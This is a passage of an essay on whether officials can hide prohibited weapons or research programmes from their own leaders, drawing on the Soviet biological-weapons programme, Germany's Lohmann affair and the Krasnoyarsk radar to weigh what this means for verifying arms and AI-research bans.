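# Whether a state can hide a prohibited weapons or research programme from its own leader, and what that means for verifying bans

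## What a leader can know about a prohibited programme

A state's promise to give up a weapon or a line of research usually comes from its leader, meaning here the head of state or government whose word commits the country. Scientists, officers and plant managers do the work, ministries pay for it, and the leader hears about it, if at all, through them. If a leader denies that the country has a prohibited programme (organised work on a technology that a treaty or the state's own declared policy forbids), a foreign government has to ask both whether the leader is honest and whether the leader knows if one exists. Most of the evidence on this comes from the history of weapons, but the same doubts apply to proposals for an international ban on some kinds of AI research.

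On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, saying their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological-weapons programme, which a 1972 treaty forbade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, had defected to Britain the previous October and described the programme to the British. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asked Lev Zaikov for a report on it. Zaikov oversaw the arms industry and sat on the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. His letter to Gorbachev is dated 15 May. The journalist David Hoffman obtained a copy from the papers of a Central Committee official. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), he calls the letter a very selective account, and evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev as well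 as to foreigners.

### Four situations

A leader in Gorbachev's place may stand in one of four relations to the programme.

1. The leader ordered it, or approved it knowing what it was.
2. The leader did not start it, but learned of it from others and let it run.
3. The leader avoided hearing about it. This is wilful ignorance: a choice not to ask, or not to be told, about something one suspects.
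4. Officials deceived the leader, who asked, or would have wanted to know, and got false or incomplete reports.

A leader who denies the programme is lying in the first two situations and mistaken in the fourth, where the programme may well be unauthorised, meaning that he never approved it or has ordered it stopped. The third situation is harder to classify, because a leader who suspects a programme exists but avoids confirming his suspicion can deny it without saying anything he knows to be false.

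Wilful ignorance is easy to confuse with plausible denial, the practice of arranging orders and records so that a leader can later deny knowledge. A leader who gives an order orally and leaves no written record can deny knowing about a programme, as can one who declines a briefing, but only the first actually knows about it. Historians who find an empty file decades later may be unable to tell which happened.

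Real cases also blur the line between ordering a programme and permitting it. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar at the University of Maryland who co-wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, dates its great expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, attributes the approval to the party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev. That sounds as if the leadership ordered the programme, but his co-author describes less direct control. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and gave his defence minister a free hand, so the Politburo probably let the General Staff, the military's planning headquarters, decide what genetic engineering could do for warfare. Soviet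 officials used the phrase "there is an opinion" to describe how such things worked: once they understood that Brezhnev favoured a course, they did what it required without questioning it. On this account, Brezhnev may have done little more than endorse modern biotechnology and sign a secret edict giving it military priority, while others decided what the edict meant.

Zilinskas reasons partly by analogy here. His evidence on Brezhnev's habits comes from interviews with Soviet planners. About nine-tenths of the interviews, by his own estimate, concern nuclear weapons, and the word "biological" does not appear in the two published volumes. Still, the point about delegation is plausible, and it also matters for the third situation. A leader who leaves a subject to others because it bores or frightens him has the same gap in his knowledge as a wilfully ignorant one, but he is not wilfully ignorant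 unless he also suspects something.

A leader's situation can also change. He may inherit a programme from a predecessor who ordered it, hear a partial account of it in his first year, order some of it closed, and then receive false reports about the closure. Asking only whether he "knew" does not distinguish between these stages.

### Existence and details

Much of the disagreement over particular leaders shrinks when knowing that a programme exists is distinguished from knowing its details. Leitenberg holds that Politburo documents establish "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme, and also that military officials "habitually lied" to him and the Politburo. These claims are compatible because officials can mislead a leader about the size, purpose or progress of a programme he has known about for years. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2011) likewise includes,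 among possible explanations for Gorbachev's failure to end the programme, that he did not know its full details.

Someone who knew only that "we do some work in this area" could have pictured a few laboratories, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger. Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, spread over the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight of the plants were held in reserve, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to do so. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems.

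Whether the work is legal can also depend on its details. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets states study dangerous germs in order to defend against them, and Zilinskas describes Soviet offensive and defensive work going on side by side, often in the same institutes. An official could therefore tell a leader, accurately, that an institute was growing anthrax and testing vaccines, but leave out what else it was doing with the anthrax, and so leave him believing that his country was complying with the treaty. This kind of deception is hard to catch because everything in the report would be true.

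A leader who knows that a programme exists is lying when he says there is none, and foreign governments can confront him with evidence and expect him to recognise it. But to end the programme, he also needs to know which sites, units and budget lines are involved and who is in charge. Without those details, he can admit the violation and still fail to stop it.

### How reports reach a leader

Information about a weapons programme usually passes through several levels before it reaches the leader. Laboratory heads report to the director of their institute, who reports to a ministry or a military directorate. The ministry passes a summary to whatever body coordinates the arms industry, and that body briefs the leader or a small committee around the leader. Zilinskas describes a Soviet system with nine defence-industry ministries and well over forty research institutes serving the military at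 the bottom. Above them were the General Staff and a coordinating Military-Industrial Commission, then the party's defence department and a Defence Council, and finally the Politburo. Nobody at the top could read everything from below, so people at each level had to decide what to leave out, and their own standing often depended on the decision.

Bad news about a weapons programme does not always reach the top. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that senior officers learned of the accident but nobody informed the city's officials or the Defence Ministry in Moscow. This is a secondary account and should be treated with some caution. If it is right, Moscow probably still found out before long, because Zilinskas records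 that production at the plant shut down shortly afterwards and moved to Kazakhstan, which a local commander could hardly have arranged alone.

Other reports are exaggerated on their way up to the leader. Zilinskas cites many instances in which Soviet military intelligence gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American strength. The General Staff then passed them to the Politburo and won money for the projects it favoured. People in the germ-weapons programme also heard false claims about the United States. Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all attended security-service briefings where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons, years after it had stopped. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have seen enough raw reporting to know this was false. They did not necessarily pass that reporting on,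 and a decision-maker further along the chain had no independent way to dispute the claim.

Compartmentation further limits what a leader can know. It divides secret work so that each person learns only the part his task requires, which limits the damage one spy or defector can do. Most governments use it for their most sensitive work, legal or not, but the Soviet Union took it to an extreme. Zilinskas estimates that around 1970 only a few people, even inside the General Staff, knew anything about the existing germ-weapons programme or the plan to enlarge it. Staff who needed the whole picture later received a special "F clearance". He argues that the programme ranked above even nuclear weapons in secrecy because it was about to become illegal and nuclear weapons were not.

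A leader may in principle see anything in a secret programme, but he has to know what to ask for. Politburo papers referred to the germ-weapons programme as "Special Problems", a label an uninitiated reader would not understand. Compartmentation also excludes the people who might have contradicted a false report. In an ordinary policy dispute, a leader can compare the finance ministry's figures with the defence ministry's or ask an outside expert, but when a programme is tightly compartmented, only the people who run it have the facts.

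Information about secret programmes does leak, but mostly between people of similar rank. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, but many picked up fragments from military colleagues at work or in relaxed moments, and historians learned a good part of what they know this way. Such gossip seems much less likely to reach a head of government, who has few equals and whose visitors are careful about what they say.

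### Why the people who know may not tell

Secrecy explains how officials can mislead a leader. Their reasons for wanting to are part of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts for you but knows more than you and has his own aims. Suppose a householder pays a builder to remove the old lead pipes behind the kitchen wall. A week later the wall has fresh plaster and the builder says the pipes are gone. The builder knows whether this is true, but the householder can see only the plaster. Leaving the pipes in would have saved the builder several days of dirty work for the same fee. The householder can open the wall, bring in a second builder to look, or hold back part of the payment until a water test comes in clean, but each option would cost him money or damage his relationship with the builder.

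The people in a weapons programme also have aims of their own. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the Soviet leadership to pursue genetically engineered weapons, seems to have cared little for weapons as such. Several of the scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought that he wanted influence, and money to hand out to favoured institutes. He is said to have remarked that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas concedes that the line may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side for decades, had to protect his programme from colleagues who thought it useless. Both men therefore had reasons to be selective in what they told their superiors, even if they were loyal.

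A householder who doubts one builder can ask another, but secrecy denies a leader that second opinion. When Gorbachev wanted to know about the germ-weapons programme, he asked Zaikov, who, as Hoffman told HuffPost, was in charge of the arms industry. Zaikov was therefore the official with the most to explain. A leader does have one advantage over the householder, the power to dismiss people, and Zaikov owed his post to Gorbachev. Many officials tell their leaders the truth most of the time, because they share the leader's aims or because being caught in a lie would ruin them. The theory is a reason to expect distortion where the work is secret and the agents have a stake in it, but it cannot settle whether any particular leader was deceived.

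### What the treaties forbid, and why the leader's knowledge matters

Two treaties recur in these cases. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 agree not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site checks, but Leitenberg recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The BWC therefore has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, and in 1986 members agreed to exchange information about some of their laboratories. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 accept a similar ban on chemical weapons, which also covers their use, and must declare and destroy any they hold. The CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its staff observe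 the destruction of stocks and visit declared military and industrial sites. A member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects.

Verification methods allow one state to become justifiably confident that another is keeping an agreement. Where they are missing, as under the BWC, other states rely on what a government tells them about itself. The Soviet Union's first information exchange, in October 1987, listed five laboratories under the Defence Ministry. Leitenberg (1996) notes in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that another system of laboratories, under nominally civilian agencies, became known only with the 1989 exchange and Pasechnik's disclosures. A leader who relied on the same officials for information could not have corrected the list.

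A leader can also give a false assurance in good faith. In April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin issued a decree banning biological work on Russian territory that breached the BWC. Two years later American officials said they had evidence that an offensive programme was continuing, and that Yeltsin's decrees had "not filtered down to the working levels". Leitenberg instead describes Yeltsin as unconcerned and essentially oblivious. If the officials were right, what Yeltsin told his American and British counterparts was sincere but false. Diplomats who had come to trust him, or analysts who studied him for signs of lying, could have judged his honesty correctly and still not known what the laboratories were doing.

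## The view that leaders know

If American officials described Yeltsin correctly, his position should be rare. A large prohibited programme needs money, buildings and staff that only the top of a government can grant. An official who set one up without approval would risk his career, and in some countries his life. When foreign governments have caught a state breaking an arms agreement, the breach has usually been state policy. Anyone who accepts these points should presume that a leader who denies a large programme is lying, unless there is specific evidence that his officials deceived him.

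The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a good test of the claims about money and risk, because it was the largest ever built and historians have worked out roughly how it was approved.

### How the Soviet programme won approval

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union's older and much smaller germ-weapons programme was going badly. Igor Domaradskij, later a scientist at Biopreparat, told Zilinskas that the military command had considered closing it. General Smirnov, who ran the programme, could hardly have rebuilt it around genetic engineering with his own resources. None of the defence-industry ministries worked on modern biotechnology. Few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose theories displaced orthodox genetics until 1964.

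The people who wanted a new programme therefore had to ask for it. Ovchinnikov was well placed to do so because he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo and also advised the Military-Industrial Commission. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to ask for a long-term commitment and state resources on the scale of the nuclear-weapons effort. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy of Sciences had described it to him. He was certain that Ovchinnikov would not have sent it without strong support from senior academicians, including the Academy's president.

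Several approvals followed, beginning with a secret edict in 1971 that gave biotechnology military priority and, according to Zilinskas, ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1972 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, set up a council on molecular biology and genetics. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), its members came from the Defence Ministry, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers formally created Biopreparat by joint decree in 1973. Vadim Ivanov, who later directed Ovchinnikov's old institute, said in 2013 that all the work had proceeded under three joint decrees by these two bodies, in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

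On the military side, the General Staff replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new 15th Directorate and kept him in charge. Zilinskas cites a Defence Ministry decree of January 1973 and a Central Committee decision of June 1973 as its founding documents. If those dates are right, the ministry acted five months before the party formally decided, and the Central Committee may have ratified what the generals had already begun.

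The founding documents remain classified, so all of this rests on later testimony and a few references. Zilinskas is not quite consistent about who made the decision. He thinks the Politburo left it to the General Staff, but he writes elsewhere that the Politburo decided in the end. On either reading, the promoters asked the top leadership for money and got it from the party and the government together. Ivanov says the decrees set five institutes of the Academy of Sciences to work, along with others under the health and agriculture ministries, which a general acting on his own could not have done.

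### Cover and size

Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian half, reported to the 15th Directorate but had a legitimate industrial cover, which Soviet officials called a "legend". The country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, so one more organisation in the field would not have looked odd. Much of the cover was real. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes a staff divided about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes.

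Military officers at Biopreparat posed as civilians. Ken Alibek, an army colonel, became its first deputy chief in 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that Alibek never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one showing his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee. The work was also part of national planning. The Military-Industrial Commission, which effectively controlled two-thirds of Soviet industrial enterprises, gave Biopreparat a Five-Year Plan with nearly 300 projects, and a separate directorate monitored progress.

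Estimates of how many people the programme employed differ by a factor of nearly three. FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that the total was over 60,000, and that he had been responsible for about 32,000 of them at Biopreparat's 40 facilities. Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the highest figure, about 70,000, including some 40,000 at Biopreparat, roughly 15,000 at the Defence Ministry and about 10,000 at the Agriculture Ministry. It counts 47 non-military facilities and five military ones.

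Tucker took his total from Alibek, so the two high figures come from one witness. FAS's upper figure of 32,000 matches the number Alibek gave Congress for Biopreparat alone, which suggests that the low range may leave out most of the military and agricultural staff. All the figures describe the programme at its peak or in its last years, and it was presumably much smaller in the 1970s. Even the lowest figure, though, is enough for the argument about money. The government had to fund salaries, equipment and buildings for 25,000 people, and it is very hard to see how a ministry could have done that without the people who set its budget knowing.

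### Secrecy toward subordinates

Compartmentation can keep a leader uninformed, but in the Soviet programme its best-documented effect was on people lower down, such as the Biopreparat managers who were not cleared for high-level decisions. When Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, none had had access to the plans. Alibek was second in command at Biopreparat when he first met officers from the General Staff group that would arm bombers and missiles with its products. He did not ask which cities they had in mind and was not told.

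This is roughly what one would expect if leaders know, and the full picture exists only near the top.

But the same secrecy makes the witnesses less useful. At the start of that meeting in 1988, the commander of the 15th Directorate told Alibek of a decision "at the highest levels" to arm SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States, with disease agents. Alibek could not find out whether this meant the party's General Secretary, the defence minister or a handful of generals. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their conclusion that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. A defector's report that the leadership ordered something is good evidence that his superiors told him so, but much weaker evidence that the leader was involved.

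### What officials risked

The Communist Party controlled appointments throughout Soviet science through a system known as *nomenklatura*. Each party committee kept a list of posts that nobody could take up or leave without its permission. The Politburo's list included the presidency of the Academy of Sciences. The Central Committee's secretariat approved institute directors, regional committees approved laboratory heads, and local committees approved institute librarians. Zilinskas takes this description from a history of science under Stalin, but thinks the system still largely worked this way under Brezhnev. An institute director who began making weapons on his own initiative would have been hiding them from the people who could dismiss him.

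Older officials had seen much worse than dismissal. Yakov Fishman, who founded the Soviet germ-weapons programme in the 1920s, fell victim to Stalin's purges in 1937, and the secret police arrested other microbiologists and put them to work as prisoners. Smirnov lost his post as health minister in 1952. Lavrenty Beria, one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, asked several times for permission to arrest him, but Stalin refused. After that experience, Smirnov seems unlikely to have run a vast programme for decades without making sure that somebody powerful had approved it.

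This argument has two weaknesses. First, nothing suggests that Fishman or the others were punished for doing weapons work without permission. The purges show that falling out of favour was dangerous, but not that the state was good at catching disobedience. Second, by the 1980s punishment could be light. Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology repeats a story from Domaradskij's memoir about a scientist named Anisimov, who developed an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularemia at the military institute in Sverdlovsk in 1984. When he moved to a Biopreparat facility, he stole a sample to earn a doctorate with it. He denied the theft, but his culture carried a biochemical marker unique to the Sverdlovsk strain. Senior officials reportedly covered up the incident.

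Stealing a sample is a much smaller act than running an unauthorised programme, and the story comes from one memoir. Still, the threat of punishment depends on somebody reporting the offence, and Anisimov's superiors apparently preferred not to. The same fear that may keep officials from starting something forbidden can also keep them from telling their superiors that it has happened.

### Other violations

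Rulers have backed large violations elsewhere too. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) studies cases in which nobody now disputes the breach. Hitler rearmed Germany in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles, at first secretly and from March 1935 openly. North Korea broke a series of nuclear agreements under Kim Jong Il, who believed his regime's survival was at stake. The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty with the United States allowed new radars of this kind only on the edge of the country and facing outward. Its receiver building was 270 feet tall and visible to American satellites, so its builders can hardly have been hiding it from Moscow. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 probably belongs here as well. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear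 Weapons Development* (2016) describes a coordinated deception that lasted years and involved thousands of people, and when the United States bombed the programme in 1991, American officials believed it was much smaller than it was. Saddam Hussein almost certainly approved the effort, though this is an inference from its scale.

Germany's elected governments of the 1920s never accepted Versailles as legitimate, but it was the army and its industrial partners who were determined to evade the disarmament terms. Koch and colleagues describe the political leaders as either sympathetic to the army or too weak to resist it because it was so popular. Both descriptions imply that the leaders had some idea of what was going on. The German case therefore supports the view that leaders know about large violations, but not the stronger view that they control them. Under pressure from a foreign government,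 such a leader could confirm the violation but might not be able to end it.

A count of exposed violations also leaves out those that nobody exposed. Foreign intelligence services are good at noticing enormous radars and new factories, which take a government's support to build. A small laboratory hidden from its own government would be among the hardest violations to find, so the absence of such laboratories from the list is weak evidence that they are rare.

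### Successors and small programmes

Even if Brezhnev knowingly approved the Soviet programme, that would not show what later leaders knew. He died in November 1982, and the third leader after him took office in March 1985. By then the programme had its own plants and staff and a place in the state plan. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists at the Academy, the 15th Directorate and senior officials of the Military-Industrial Commission. These people could have kept the work going for some time without asking a new leader to decide anything.

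A defender of the view can reply that officials had to go back to the leadership for more money, and the joint decrees of 1981 and 1985 do look like renewals. This is reasonable, but it depends on what the decrees said. Ivanov, who praised the decrees, spoke of "biosecurity" and of being ready to ward off threats. If the drafts used similar language, a new leader could have approved one believing he was paying for vaccines and detectors.

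Some of this doubt extends to Brezhnev. In June 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology because of its value for medicine and agriculture. Ovchinnikov would hardly have mentioned weapons to an American, but he may well have made the civilian case to Brezhnev too, alongside the military one. Because the archives are closed, outsiders can't tell how much of each Brezhnev heard. Approval of a large budget is strong evidence that a leader knew a programme existed, but weaker evidence that he knew its purpose.

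The argument from money is weak for small programmes, which an agency can pay for with funds it already has. Fishman took charge of the Red Army's chemical agency in 1925, and one of his first acts was to set up a small germ-weapons laboratory in Moscow. A secret decree established a full programme only in 1928, after he had reported to the defence commissar that the idea was feasible. No treaty forbade such research at the time, so Fishman was not concealing a violation, but he began the work well before the formal order.

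An American episode comes closer to unauthorised activity. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969, but the operation then sent messages through a double agent claiming that the programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg reports that the operation was unsupervised and that other government agencies didn't know about these messages. The CIA and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, learned of them only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The operation made no weapons and broke no treaty, but it undercut the president's declared policy for about a year before his security staff noticed. It needed no new institutes and probably no money that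 had to be requested from him.

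## The view that leaders can be deceived

The American deception operation lasted as long as it did partly because its managers did not have to ask the White House for anything. People who think leaders can be deceived believe that something similar happens with prohibited work itself. They can accept that large programmes cost money and that the leadership usually approves the spending. But they argue that the officials who run secret work largely decide what leaders hear about it, so leaders may sign budgets, answer foreign protests and make promises without knowing the facts that matter.

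### How subordinates can mislead a leader

Heads of government are rarely engineers or microbiologists, and whether a piece of equipment breaks a treaty can depend on technical facts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, treated radars that warn of a missile attack differently from radars that guide interceptors. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) explains that the two kinds differ in location, operating frequency and design. If generals tell their leader that a radar tracks satellites, the leader can't check this by looking at a photograph.

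The organisations concerned may be able to keep out even a leader's independent expert. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev invite Americans to Sary Shagan, a test site where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the committee refused. Velikhov did not get the visitors in until more than two years later. Soviet leaders already knew that the American claims were false, so nobody was deceiving Gorbachev about the lasers, but the same resistance could keep a false report from being exposed.

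Bad news also gets lost on its way up. Suppose a laboratory head writes that a project breaks a treaty, and the warning has to pass through five offices to reach the leader. If each office has a four-in-five chance of passing it on in recognisable form, the chance that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A second, independent chain of offices would raise the chance that at least one warning arrives to about 55 per cent, and a third to about 70. Compartmentation tends to leave a leader with only one chain. These numbers are invented, and real offices influence each other. An official who expects his superior to suppress a warning, for example, may not send it. But the example shows why a leader gains more from a second source than from making the first slightly more honest.

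Officials have more reason to soften bad news when the leader punishes people for it. Political scientists call a version of this the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can rely on what they tell him. Officials have a further reason to stay silent about prohibited work, because anyone who reports it usually has to explain his own part in it. If he has already given the leader a false assurance, telling the truth will expose that too, and his position gets worse each time he repeats it. A leader who asks the same question every year may therefore keep getting the same false answer.

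Officials can also mislead a leader with a legal label. If they label all their work defensive research, they can tell him that the country makes no biological weapons, and may believe it themselves. The leader ought to decide whether the label is right, but the officials who chose it have already made that decision. Government lawyers could reconsider it if they had clearance to see the work, though they would probably start from the programme's own description.

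A new leader is easier to deceive because he does not know what to ask about. His officials brief him on what he has to decide, and a programme that is already in the budget may need no decision for years. Brezhnev and the two Soviet leaders after him died in office, so they could not brief their successors. Future leaders did not always learn important secrets while serving near the top, either. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, said in 1989 that he and Gorbachev had learned of the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan from radio and press reports, although both were alternate members of the Politburo when it happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Shevardnadze had good reason to distance himself from an unpopular war, but if he was telling the truth, the inner circle could also have hidden a few laboratories from them.

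### The Lohmann affair

Germany's secret naval spending in the 1920s is an unusually well-documented case of a subordinate hiding prohibited work from his superiors. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have submarines or military aircraft. In early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the navy's transport division, took charge of the "black" funds that the navy used to get round the treaty. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based on captured naval papers and cabinet records, puts the initial funds at $25 million or more, from the sale of warships and submarines scrapped on Allied orders. Nearly $5 million came later from other sources. Unlike the founders of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, Lohmann therefore had a large sum that he could spend without asking the government for it each year. He chose the one inspector who audited his accounts, and the inspector had no authority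 to question what the money was for.

Much of the money went on serious military work. Lohmann subsidised a submarine design office in the Netherlands run by three German shipyards. The office kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy company, and in 1926 Lohmann and another officer arranged for a Spanish yard at Cadiz to build one of its designs. He also paid several aircraft makers, bought another, and financed a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year.

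Lohmann's superiors knew the general purpose of his projects. The navy's commander, Admiral Paul Behnke, and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, trusted him and seem to have let him act as he saw fit. They or their successors agreed to most of the projects at the start, but Lohmann founded some that even the navy's commander did not know about. By about 1926 the funds were running down and he was trying to replenish them through business. One of his companies tried to take the British bacon market from the Danes and was bankrupt by mid-1927. Another was meant to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice.

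Lohmann's most elaborate deception concerned Phoebus, a film company with capital of only about $1 million, to which he gave more than $2.5 million between 1924 and 1927. He wanted patriotic films and hoped to use the company's foreign offices for intelligence work. He told his superiors about only one of five grants, a bank loan in March 1926 that the government had to guarantee. To get their signatures, he told them that another company, Lignose, had also guaranteed the loan and would bear any loss. He did not mention that he had promised Lignose in writing that it would never have to pay. In 1927 he guaranteed two more loans by signing in the name of the German state himself, without telling his superiors.

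Lohmann was exposed because Phoebus fell behind on its payments. A former director with a grudge told Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, about the guarantees, and Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. Wenkel thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right. He had come across the bank that Lohmann used to pay for most of his projects, but he never found the submarines.

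What the head of government, Chancellor Wilhelm Marx, knew before then is less clear. In *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, an outline that prosecutors later used at Nuremberg, the German general Scherff wrote that the navy armed "behind the back of the Reich Government" until the Lohmann case, and with its "tacit approval" from 1928. Taken literally, this means Marx and the chancellors before him were deceived. But Scherff was writing under Hitler and had some reason to credit the navy with defying the republic. Gessler also belonged to the government, and the German parliament, the Reichstag, had voted some of the money that the armed services used to exceed the treaty's limits. Marx's cabinet was anxious to hush up the affair as fast as possible, so it evidently understood what a full inquiry might uncover.

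Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928, gave the opposite account at his trial. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he testifies that the government had approved the navy's breaches, and he agrees that it kept them secret for domestic political reasons. Raeder was defending himself against charges of planning a war, so he had reason to share the responsibility. His account also conflicts with Scherff less than it first appears to, because the list of breaches in front of him came from the early 1930s, after Lohmann's time. The chancellors of the mid-1920s probably knew that the armed services were evading Versailles in some ways but had little idea what Lohmann was doing.

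The cabinet let the work continue after learning of it. It pressured the *Tageblatt* to keep quiet and retired Lohmann on a reduced pension, partly because a court martial would have been public. It then set up a commission of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the head of the state audit office to approve every secret project. According to the CIA, spending on illegal operations rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, a larger scale than under Lohmann. That seems inconsistent with the nearly $30 million he reportedly spent in less than five years, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Still, spending clearly rose after 1928. If a foreign government had alerted Marx to Lohmann's projects in 1926, the violation would have continued.

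### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide from Moscow, so the claim is that the military misled civilian leaders about its purpose, and therefore about whether it was legal.

Construction of the station began around 1979, about six years before Gorbachev took office. The Soviet Union wanted warning of missiles coming from the north-east, but a site that the ABM Treaty allowed, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. According to two former Soviet arms-control experts quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards a cheaper site inland after much internal debate. Soviet officials told the Americans that the station was for tracking objects in space, a cover story that Krepon considers not entirely false.

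On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth and the whole history about the station". The Los Angeles Times understood him to imply that civilian leaders had rejected American complaints because the military had misled them about the radar's capability and purpose. A second report, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, quotes him as saying the leadership took four years to "sort out matters with this station", which could just as well describe a long argument.

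The story is plausible for Gorbachev's first year or so. In June 1986 CIA analysts correctly concluded in an internal report that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. In public, American officials also argued that its position suited it to directing a missile defence. A Soviet general could therefore have truthfully told Gorbachev that the Americans had misjudged the radar, without adding that it broke the treaty anyway.

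After 1986 the story is much harder to believe. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Central Committee's defence department, wrote in a reference note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland (Katayev 1986). It is not known who read the note, but Katayev prepared such notes for his superiors, so the right answer was at least available close to the top. In September 1987 Velikhov took members of the US Congress and journalists to the site, where they shot more than 1,000 photographs. On 23 October Gorbachev told US secretary of state George Shultz that construction would stop for a year.

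A month later six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and Zaikov, signed a memorandum on how to handle the dispute, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Hoffman calls Shevardnadze's later claim "dubious" because he signed this memorandum. His signature is strong evidence against the claim but not quite proof, because the signatories never admit a violation. They put the word in quotation marks and complain about American radars in Greenland and Britain. They do dismiss "all other" American accusations as untrue, which reads like a tacit admission about Krasnoyarsk, though it may only be loose drafting.

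The memorandum also shows how a plain finding can become vague as it moves up the hierarchy. Its signatories attached a draft resolution for the Central Committee. Anyone there who read only these papers would have learned that the Americans objected to the radar and that a bargain might be possible, but not that a senior member of the committee's own staff thought the Americans were right.

By 1988, ignorance can no longer explain the delay. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Shultz, records that he and Shevardnadze had discussed several ways to dismantle the radar. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Shevardnadze was still offering that year to turn it into a new kind of centre instead. According to the department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet negotiator, Karpov, told his American counterpart that a faction in the Kremlin strongly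 opposed destroying it. By then the leadership was arguing over whether to give up the radar, and on what terms.

Shevardnadze also had reasons to exaggerate how little he had known. If the military had misled him, he and Gorbachev carried less blame for years of false denials. He was using the radar, too, to argue that parliament should have a say in defence decisions. But he sounds more candid when he says "We should have become interested in who made the decision", which implies that the leaders were ignorant at least partly because they had not asked.

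### American biodefence projects

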